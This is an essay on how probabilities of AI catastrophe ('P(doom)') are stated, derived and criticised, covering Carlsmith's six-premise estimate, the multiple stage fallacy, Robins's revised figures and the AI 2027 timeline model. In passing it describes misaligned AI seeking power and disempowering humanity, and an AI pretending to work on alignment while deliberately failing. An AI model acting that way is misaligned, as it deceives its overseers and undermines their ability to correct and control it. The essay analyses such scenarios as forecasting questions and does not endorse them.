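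Yudkowsky objected to "the air of authority" that the numbers gave the speaker's reasoning. He wouldn't have objected if the speaker had put the reasoning in words, since safety papers can be wrong. He advised that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people should mostly avoid using a non-numerical process to turn a feeling into a figure.

He also complained that the numbers in the talk distracted people from the general rule they would have to accept, which was to ban any physics experiment whose safety argument might contain an error. He added that the numbers suggested a better paper could lower the risk, although the speaker could have said "maybe this one is wrong too" about any paper. A made-up probability can therefore look much more open to evidence than it is.

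Yudkowsky recommended against turning gut feelings into probabilities. He argued that a fielder catches a ball better by instinct than by working out a probability distribution for where it will land. This is his weakest point when the subject is AI, because fielders have learned from thousands of missed catches and nobody has had similar practice at judging the risk of human extinction. He also conceded that putting numbers on feelings can expose inconsistencies, and admitted to one of his own that he left unresolved. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he couldn't make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only once.

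Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest why stated probabilities seem authoritative. The probabilities people encounter usually come from a grounded method, such as an insurer's, so people have learned to trust a quantified risk more than a qualitative one. If Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everybody would ask for their evidence, but they think people forget to ask when the subject is AI.

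### Probabilities as reports of belief

Alexander (2024) argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "20%" is a more exact way of saying "unlikely" and doesn't imply a calculation. An expert might say that humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though reaching Andromeda would require breaking the known laws of physics. Percentages let the expert distinguish the two without inventing a scale of adverbs that everyone has to memorise.

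Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows and doesn't need to. Your probability of heads should be 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that you know is biased but not in which direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. Yet you know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the last. Similarly, when asked whether God exists, a philosopher of religion and a teenager who has barely thought about the question can both say "I'm not sure" without misleading anyone. Alexander says that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into an answer can ask.

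Alexander is right that the premise about calculation is false as a general rule. Nobody would take "I'm 70% sure I locked the door" to be the result of a calculation. Whether "there is a 25% chance of human extinction" suggests one depends on the reader and on the figure. A politician's adviser may not know, as forum regulars do, that people conventionally state such figures without calculating them. A more precise figure is also more likely to suggest a calculation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%, which looks calculated and is, since he multiplied estimates for five stages.

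His advice to ask works less well for published writing, because most readers of a post will never speak to its author. The author can instead state the basis for a number in one clause, such as "25%, mostly a gut feeling". Christiano gave a good warning of this kind. He called his numbers best guesses, told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Readers who see only "Christiano says 46%" miss that warning and might think he had a calibrated model.

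The premise that the author shows no calculation is usually true when a probability is stated alone. It is nearly true of Christiano, whose 15% and 7% add up to 22%, but who derives neither figure. Still, an author who hasn't calculated anything may have good reasons. Some people object when others answer an argument by citing AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe. Alexander defends the practice by comparing it to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. The number isn't an argument, but it points readers to a knowledgeable person whose arguments they can read. This is a fair defence of citing Bengio, who has explained his views at length, but a weak one for citing an anonymous survey respondent.

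So the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. A probability stated without a derivation misleads readers who assume a method produced it. An author can easily prevent this by calling the number a gut feeling, but that only tells readers that the number may be worthless. Critics can still ask whether anyone could have a good basis for it.

### Whether a good basis exists

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody currently has a derivation for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of such an estimate in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

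An inductive estimate is based on similar past cases. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and the answer might shift by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts as similar. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, but someone estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could at least look at past withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

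One way to get a probability is to deduce it from a trusted model of how the world works. Sherlock Holmes once gave a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he knew the man was searching six busts of Napoleon in turn for a hidden jewel. Astronomers similarly combine a model with data to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten humanity. No comparable theory relates AI progress and government to extinction. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't cover whether humans would keep control.

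The remaining basis for these probabilities is subjective judgment. The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The experts' upper quartile, 12%, was at least 100 times the forecasters' lower quartile. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anybody might offer and almost no quantitative models.

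The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance of extinction by AI. In a follow-up, researchers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. A credence that depends this heavily on the form of the question can't have much evidence or reasoning behind it, though experts' estimates may be steadier than the public's.

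Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can't justify their probabilities for AI by pointing to past success. A good record at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting aliens or AI, they say, and ordinary records can't reveal whether somebody overestimates rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their methods differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01². The random error in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so showing that F is better takes something like 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred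 million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the set-up. If G gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, G would expect about three to happen. Almost certainly none would, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal G's error, so calling this kind of error "empirically undetectable" is an overclaim. The objection about aliens is stronger, because even a forecaster who passed such a test on lotteries and asteroids might be very bad at forecasting AI.

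Narayanan and Kapoor draw a narrower conclusion than their title might suggest. They largely agree with Alexander that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't want forecasters to stop. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify, and they ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence.

### Hickman's answer

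Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everybody makes forecasts, including people who avoid numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. Her reply is good because "likely to increase x-risk" is also a probability judgment about the same unprecedented event. It is even less precise than a numerical forecast, and they left the argument for it to a later essay.

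She also thinks that changes in a forecast are informative. In her example, you put the existential risk from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. You give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and she gives it 80%. When the attack happens, you raise your estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand and she raises hers to 10.2%. The difference between these updates shows how differently you had expected things to go.

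The numbers in Hickman's example are inconsistent. If someone gives the attack a 1% chance and the catastrophe a one in a million chance overall, the attack can raise their probability of the catastrophe to at most one in ten thousand. Anything higher would mean that they had been giving the catastrophe more than a one in a million chance from the start. The error still helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "rather more worried". Even Yudkowsky allowed that numbers are good for finding inconsistencies.

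Her real example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary disagreed widely. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an unusual event without an agreed model. But troops were gathering at the border, and the outcome was known within weeks, whereas nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction in that way.

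The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hickman writes that the spread of P(doom) figures matters less than the events that might lead to catastrophe, and she wants to track who answers shorter-term questions about AI correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones. The two sides still disagree about how much a good record on milestones should make us trust someone's P(doom), and neither has data on that.

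### The nontrivial probability gambit

Sometimes an author's argument needs only a small probability. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do. Its defenders often assume that humanity is in a "time of perils," when the risk of extinction is high, but that if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that this assumption is implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. Another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell, replied that it doesn't have to be probable, because "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high in expectation.

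Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, describes a gambit for defending a claim that someone has said lacks evidence. The defender offers no more evidence but gives the claim a modest-sounding probability, then wins the argument by multiplying that probability by enormous stakes.

Thorstad's main reply is that anyone could make the same argument for any claim with high enough stakes. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. The stakes would be huge, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims about the far future, and most contradict one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. The time of perils is itself a combination of claims: that risk is very high today, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by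 four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the probability of the combination near 1% or near 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that repeating the argument quickly lowers the overall probability, since a case that relies on five separate claims, each at 1% given the others, has a probability of one in ten billion.

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He wrote that "the numbers are illustrative" and that he had been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad's earlier paper had called the time of perils "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive", as if that were enough to defeat the case for longtermism. Chappell added that he had made an exception for cases where an equally credible opposite scenario cancels the first, and that he doesn't find the carols scenario remotely as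 credible as the time of perils.

Chappell's logic is right. If success would be worth a million times as much as the alternative, a 1% chance of it is still worth ten thousand times as much, so "probably false" doesn't answer the argument. But at Thorstad's probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance is worth only a billionth as much as the alternative. The conclusion depends entirely on the probability, so an illustrative number can't settle it. Chappell accepts this when he says that his figures suffice for people who share something like his starting credences. The phrase "even just" can overclaim, because it implies that any reasonable person would accept a probability of at least 1%. Chappell could avoid this by writing "If you give this at least 1%, then the stakes are high."

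A probability that sounds modest can also be far too high. titotal imagines someone called Ed who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

### A number with a few sentences of grounds

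Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) is a long list of forecasts that he published so that people would stop misinterpreting him. Its format falls between a bare number and a full derivation. He usually defines the event, gives a probability, sketches a basic argument, and adds considerations for going higher or lower.

One estimate concerns the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort companies now put into safety, Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans. He argues that an AI may be able to solve the alignment problem without being cleverer than the best human researchers, because companies could run millions of copies of it. If such an AI arrives before the dangerous ones, it can solve the problem for us. But alignment may be unusually hard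 to automate, and a misaligned AI might pretend to work on it while deliberately failing.

A reader who disagrees knows where to start, and wouldn't if given only the 20%. The definitions also help readers compare estimates. Alexander sees a 20% chance that AIs eliminate humanity and, if they don't, a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way. The second risk adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), so his total for a ruined future is about 44%, close to Christiano's 46%. A reader who compared only the 20% with the 46% would think that they disagreed sharply.

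The grounds explain why Alexander's credence is neither tiny nor overwhelming, but not why it is 20% rather than 10% or 35%. He had a P(doom) of 20% before he took the idea of an international pause seriously. He now gives a good pause a 40% chance, which should lower his number to 12% if a pause removed the danger. He keeps it at 20%, partly because pauses are likelier in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and partly because a pause mostly delays the danger, and P(doom) doesn't measure delay. He suspects that his real figure is a few points above 20% if he ignores the possibility of a pause and a few points below if he includes it, but he rounds both to 20% because people get angry at numbers like 18%. He admits that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low.

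For this reason, readers shouldn't treat the difference between Alexander's 20% and somebody else's 15% as a disagreement about AI, though the 20% can still be honest. Elsewhere in the list, he puts the chance of humanity destroying itself during a thirty-year pause at 5% each for bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. He calls these "fake numbers", which is enough for readers to know how to use them.

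### Two people at 25%

Alexander's coins illustrate what a probability leaves out. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and another lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely. Your initial probability of heads is 50% for each coin. You toss each once and both land on heads. Your probability of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is now 82% for the biased one, because the first toss was strong evidence about the direction of the bias.

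In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser separate probability from confidence, which is how sound analysts think the basis for their estimate is. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have a rigorous study showing a tied race, or may not have looked at the race at all. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could shift the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and judge that AI forecasts do badly on the first two.

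Two people at 25% can differ most in the remaining element, responsiveness to new information. Suppose Lena thinks everything depends on how hard alignment is. She puts the probability of doom at 45% if alignment is hard and 5% if it is easy. Tariq thinks politics will decide the outcome whatever the researchers find, so he puts it at 27% if alignment is hard and 23% if it is easy. Both consider hard and easy equally likely, which gives each of them an overall probability of 25%.

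Researchers then publish a result that was four times as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. Both Lena and Tariq should now put the chance that it is hard at 80%. Lena's P(doom) rises to 37%, and Tariq's to about 26%. If the result had pointed just as strongly the other way, Lena's would have fallen to 13% and Tariq's to about 24%. Both responses are reasonable because Lena and Tariq had different reasons for their initial 25%, though a survey would have recorded the same answer from both.

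How well supported a probability is may not matter for a single choice that can't wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that standard decision theory treats a well-supported 25% and a shaky one alike. The difference matters a great deal to someone who can pay for more evidence before choosing. Lena should want research into how hard alignment is before she commits to a plan, while Tariq would learn little from that research and should spend the money on diplomacy.

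Confidence also affects what people think they are entitled to do. In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he gave the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and a low-confidence estimate couldn't justify a strike. If Hayden had reported only how likely he thought it was, Bush would have had a much stronger case for bombing.

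Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about the weather, but he dislikes demands for "meta-probabilities", which he thinks make sense only in toy examples. An author can give conditional probabilities instead. If Lena wrote "25%, but 45% if alignment proves hard and 5% if it proves easy", readers would know both what she believes and what would change her mind. Christiano's remark that he might say 33% one day and 66% another shows how imprecise his number is, but those swings were mostly noise, and readers can't learn from them which discoveries would change his estimate.

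Stating only a lower bound on a probability can mislead readers. Open Philanthropy gave "at least 10%" and "at least 1%" for transformative AI within twenty years. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected that lower bounds are easier to argue for and may be enough to justify a grant, but they leave readers anchored to the lowest number without ever learning the actual estimate.

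## Whether showing the calculation justifies the number

Joseph Carlsmith's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), contains probably the best-known attempt to derive a P(doom) step by step. Carlsmith split the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

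The rule for multiplying probabilities is a theorem. If there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and an 80% chance that the match will be stopped if it rains, there is a 40% chance that rain stops the match. The second figure has to be conditional on rain, because the overall chance of a stoppage also covers dry days.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

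| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
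| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He gives reasons for most of the figures. For instance, he puts a 20% chance on the second premise being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any one of them planning. But he has still replaced one bare credence with six on narrower questions, because his reasons, like those for Alexander's 20%, don't single out 80% for that premise over 70% or 90%. The 65% for the first premise rests on a forecast of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss.

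In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no reason for the change and no new figures for the premises, so the later estimate has no derivation and readers can only guess what changed his mind. Doubling the fifth premise to 80% would produce 10.3%, which would mean he had become less confident that humanity could recover from a trillion-dollar disaster. Raising the first premise to 90% and the third to 60% would produce 10.7%, which would mean he expected faster progress and harder alignment.

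### How far the answer moves

Few people could say whether they believe the third premise at 40% or at 50%. Adding ten percentage points to only the first five premises raises the final estimate from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. A reader could accept Carlsmith's reasoning, differ from him on those premises by an amount that neither would notice in conversation, and end up with more than twice his estimate or about a third of it.

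Errors in the premises' probabilities partly cancel if some are too high and others too low, but not if a generally hopeful or gloomy author skews them all in the same direction. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% with low-end figures for every premise to about 40% with high-end figures. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He reported all this, asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and rounded his calculated 5.14% to "~5%".

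### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks derivations like this tend to come out too low, and calls the error the multiple stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three complaints:

- People multiply probabilities that aren't properly conditional. Even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had all come true.
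- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can drive an answer towards zero by listing more stages.

The coins from the previous section show how much the first mistake can matter. The chance of six heads in a row from a fair coin is 1.6%. For the coin with a 90–10 bias in an unknown direction, someone who ignores the connection between tosses would again answer 1.6%. The right answer is about 27%, because half the time the coin favours heads and will probably keep landing that way. Stages that share a cause behave like tosses of the biased coin. If Trump got through the first three, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

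Yudkowsky had also attacked a post by jefftk, who had estimated by stages whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. jefftk replied that a footnote in the post had made the probabilities conditional, that there was only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed. He defended the method in general by saying that businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps and become customers, and that it works better than guessing the total. This example supports the arithmetic, but a business can count how many people pass each step, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

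### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that an author who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put each of *n* stages near 50%, which pulls the final estimate towards 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, and Soares worried that the multi-stage format had produced it.

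Carlsmith anticipated the worry. An appendix compresses the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The match is only a weak reply, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent instead of estimating them separately. He also admitted that thinking in six premises for so long had weakened the check.

Soares tried the test on himself. He gave the premises in the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, he chose figures quickly and got 69%. The extra stages lowered his answer by eight points, though he had the fallacy in mind as he chose the figures. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, may have shown the same effect when they reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole claim was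 1%. The product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products, so the format may explain only part of that gap.

Soares's more original objection is that a moderate-looking person could conclude that catastrophe is likely or unlikely by choosing which outcome to break into conditions. Carlsmith's catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares instead supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He offered these figures as an illustration and didn't endorse them.

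Eli Lifland, whom Alexander lists at 35%, made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith framed the goal as avoiding a catastrophe, when it should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since a world that has avoided one so far may still be in danger.

Carlsmith answered that the three conditions for survival aren't all strictly necessary. People might get lucky with less than twenty years, or the problem might be easy enough for mediocre researchers to solve. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving when the conditions aren't all met, its overall chance would be about 46% rather than 22.5%. He thinks some claims do require many things to happen, and that a good derivation shows how many. For example, it makes sense to multiply probabilities when somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and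 be struck by lightning on the same day.

I think Carlsmith is right about this and "multiple stage fallacy" is a poor name, because having multiple stages isn't the mistake. Someone who accuses an argument of this fallacy should say which premise is unnecessary or which conditional probability is too low, as Soares did when he rejected two of Carlsmith's figures outright.

### Arguments for doom have stages too

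Every premise in a long argument for doom can be plausible and the conclusion still unlikely, because the premises must all be true together. *The basic case for doom* has four premises: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, they won't manage to align it, and an unaligned one will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. The essay says that none of these seems ridiculous, but also that if each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is only 1 in 16, or about 6%.

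The same arithmetic sets a high standard for very confident pessimists. To be 90% sure of a conclusion that needs six premises, a person must be, on average, more than 98% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. That confidence may be justified if one underlying fact makes all six true, but then most of the argument should be about that fact.

Some pessimists reply that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning that many separate routes lead to it and any one would be enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how this can inflate an estimate. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes each deserve 1%. An author who thinks 5% is a modest figure for each will report 50% instead of 10%. The essay adds that people usually say only that the case is disjunctive, without writing out the sum, so readers have no figures to check.

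### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, lists eleven claims that he thinks cover the reasons not to expect it. Liam Robins worked through the list in June 2025 and published a P(doom) of 2.76%. He returned to the list in August 2026 and raised his estimate to 17.42%, for reasons he gives in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). AGI here means an AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks.

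| Input | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| **Doom, from the list alone** | 30.63% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment for other people's views and history | Multiply by 0.09 | Give 60% weight to superforecasters' 0.88% |
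| **Published P(doom)** | 2.76% | 17.42% |

His other inputs didn't change. For example, he still put the chance that researchers can align a superintelligence at 20%, and the chance of peace if they do at 80%.

The second post describes the 25% for conquest as "same as before", which is probably accurate even though the first post originally used 50%. Robins revised the first post within eleven days, raising its result to 3.38%. Changing that one unexplained input from 50% to 25% accounts for the whole revision, because it raises the list's figure from 30.6% to 37.5%, and 9% of 37.5% is 3.38%.

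The table also shows that the list accounts for little of the rise to 17.42%. Robins's answer would have been 3.8% with the 2026 inputs and the 2025 adjustment, and 12.8% with the original 2025 inputs and the 2026 adjustment. He says plainly that most of the increase came from changing the model.

The 2025 adjustment was the product of three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Robins called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. As a commenter noticed, this meant his answer could never exceed 9%, even if the list had shown that doom was certain. Robins now calls the approach "completely wrong".

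The new adjustment is more sensible but just as much a judgment call. Robins describes the 60% weight as largely arbitrary. Changing it by one percentage point moves the result by 0.4 points, so even the 7 in 17.42% is uncertain, and the decimals are meaningless. He also mentions that he could have combined the two figures logarithmically, and averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives about 4.9%. The survey he used also asked superforecasters about an AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't what his own 42% measures.

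The "17.42%" in the title is false precision, because it has more digits than its basis can support. A reader will reasonably assume that the author can distinguish it from 17%, and perhaps from 17.4%. The post reports wide error bars in both directions, but only at the end. The decimals belong in the working, because without them nobody could reconstruct the calculation and find the changed input, but "roughly 5% to 20%" would have been a better title.

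### Dissolving AI Risk

Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 EA Forum essay by a user called Froolow, had already disagreed about which of two ways of averaging to use. For each premise in a Carlsmith-style argument, Froolow used the range of figures that people gave in surveys instead of a single figure. A program then generated many synthetic forecasts, each by multiplying together one possible set of answers.

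Most of the forecasts were low, because one small factor is enough to make a product small. About a third were under 1%, and 7.6% of them were above 35%. Their ordinary average was 9.65%. Froolow's headline figure was about 1.6%, a geometric mean of odds. To calculate this for two forecasts, you turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root and turn the result back into a probability. Very low forecasts lower this average much more than an ordinary one.

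A commenter on the essay argued that using the geometric mean leads to bad betting decisions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether your chance of winning is 1% or 49%. You receive $80 if you win and pay $20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so you would gain $5 a game on average and should play. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, so you would refuse if you relied on it.

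Another commenter defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, but that is a different task from averaging over ways the world might be. If the synthetic forecasts describe ways the world might be, the ordinary average is correct and the risk is 9.65%. If they describe conflicting opinions, 1.6% is defensible, but that interpretation rules out the essay's other claim, that there is a one in three chance of living in a world where the risk is under 1%.

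Froolow replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that his main point was about the spread. If we probably live in a fairly safe world but might live in a very dangerous one, it is worth the effort to find out which. That point holds despite the criticism. But people remember headline figures, and the same inputs had produced two headline figures that differed by a factor of six.

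### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future whose authors included Alexander and Lifland. Its supporting model estimated a date rather than a P(doom). The date was when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. One version started from the length of tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long they take people, and projected how quickly that length would keep doubling. A program ran the projection many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reported the spread of dates.

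In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model's structure. It objected, among other things, to the assumption, used in many of the runs, that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. In a simplified calculation where the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. An unlimited number take only 50, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in just over four years. The starting point also makes little difference. An AI that could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter would need about ten more doublings, but going from ten doublings to twenty adds only eleven months. With a constant doubling time, it would add fifty.

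If a model gives nearly the same date whatever today's systems can do, that date depends little on data about those systems. titotal also found that the curve fitted past progress badly. Growth may still speed up, as the authors argued it would, but then their argument supports the date, and the simulation adds very little.

Lifland replied for the group, accepting some of the criticisms and correcting the model and its description, but he continued to defend early dates as plausible. At least one reader found the reply unsatisfying because Lifland adopted some of titotal's points without explaining what was wrong with the others. The group released a rebuilt model at the end of the year.

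The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and took it as a reason why the authors should have submitted their work to a journal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was baffled by this inference, but a commenter under his post defended it. The commenter argued that an independent editor could have obtained such a review before publication and insisted on changes, whereas most people who saw *AI 2027* would never see titotal's reply. They would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume that the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter is right about the readers, but referees might not have caught the faults. titotal found them by studying the model in far more detail than most referees have time for, which was possible because the authors had published it.

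In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They base the new forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If they are right, the 2025 scenario will have been close on timing, but that wouldn't fix the flaws in the 2025 curve.

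### Finding the disagreement

None of these derivations made its number reliable, but they did let other people find the parts that mattered. On the three-premise version, Soares's 77% is about seventeen times Carlsmith's figure. Their different views on when the technology will arrive account for a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the difficulty of alignment and 4.8 for whether misaligned systems would then disempower humanity. If they had exchanged only "5%" and "77%", they might have argued about timelines, where they differ least.

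Robins changed his mind in public for the same reason. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded conversation about the first post, Shapira challenged the idea that AI developers' apparent calm was good evidence of safety. About ten minutes later, Robins revised his factors and moved his estimate to 8%. By 2026, he had dropped that factor.

Writing out the steps sometimes shows that people have been discussing different things. *Are we locked into P(doom)?* describes how its author helped to build a tree of the conditions for an AI catastrophe. The work stalled on questions such as what counts as a goal and whether an indifferent AI is misaligned. A list of P(doom) figures would not have shown that the group hadn't agreed on its terms.

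Finding a disagreement doesn't settle it, though. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment. They differed from him most on the fifth, which he had put at 40% and they put at 5%. Carlsmith read their reasons and changed his estimate only somewhat.

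## Slogans, titles and names that stand in for long arguments

A step-by-step argument helps readers find the step they reject, but people who hear about it second-hand often get only a title or a phrase. Carlsmith's report is titled "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" Carlsmith, who put the risk at 5%, and Soares, who put it at 77%, could both answer yes. The sentence "Power-seeking AI is an existential risk" omits the probability, the 2070 deadline, the kind of system Carlsmith had in mind and all six premises, so two people can agree with it and still want very different policies.

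Someone who knows the argument behind a short phrase can fill in what it leaves out, so brevity alone doesn't make the phrase an overclaim. But a newcomer will tend to read an unqualified sentence as a confident claim about every case. It therefore matters which qualifications the author left out and whether readers can find them elsewhere.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

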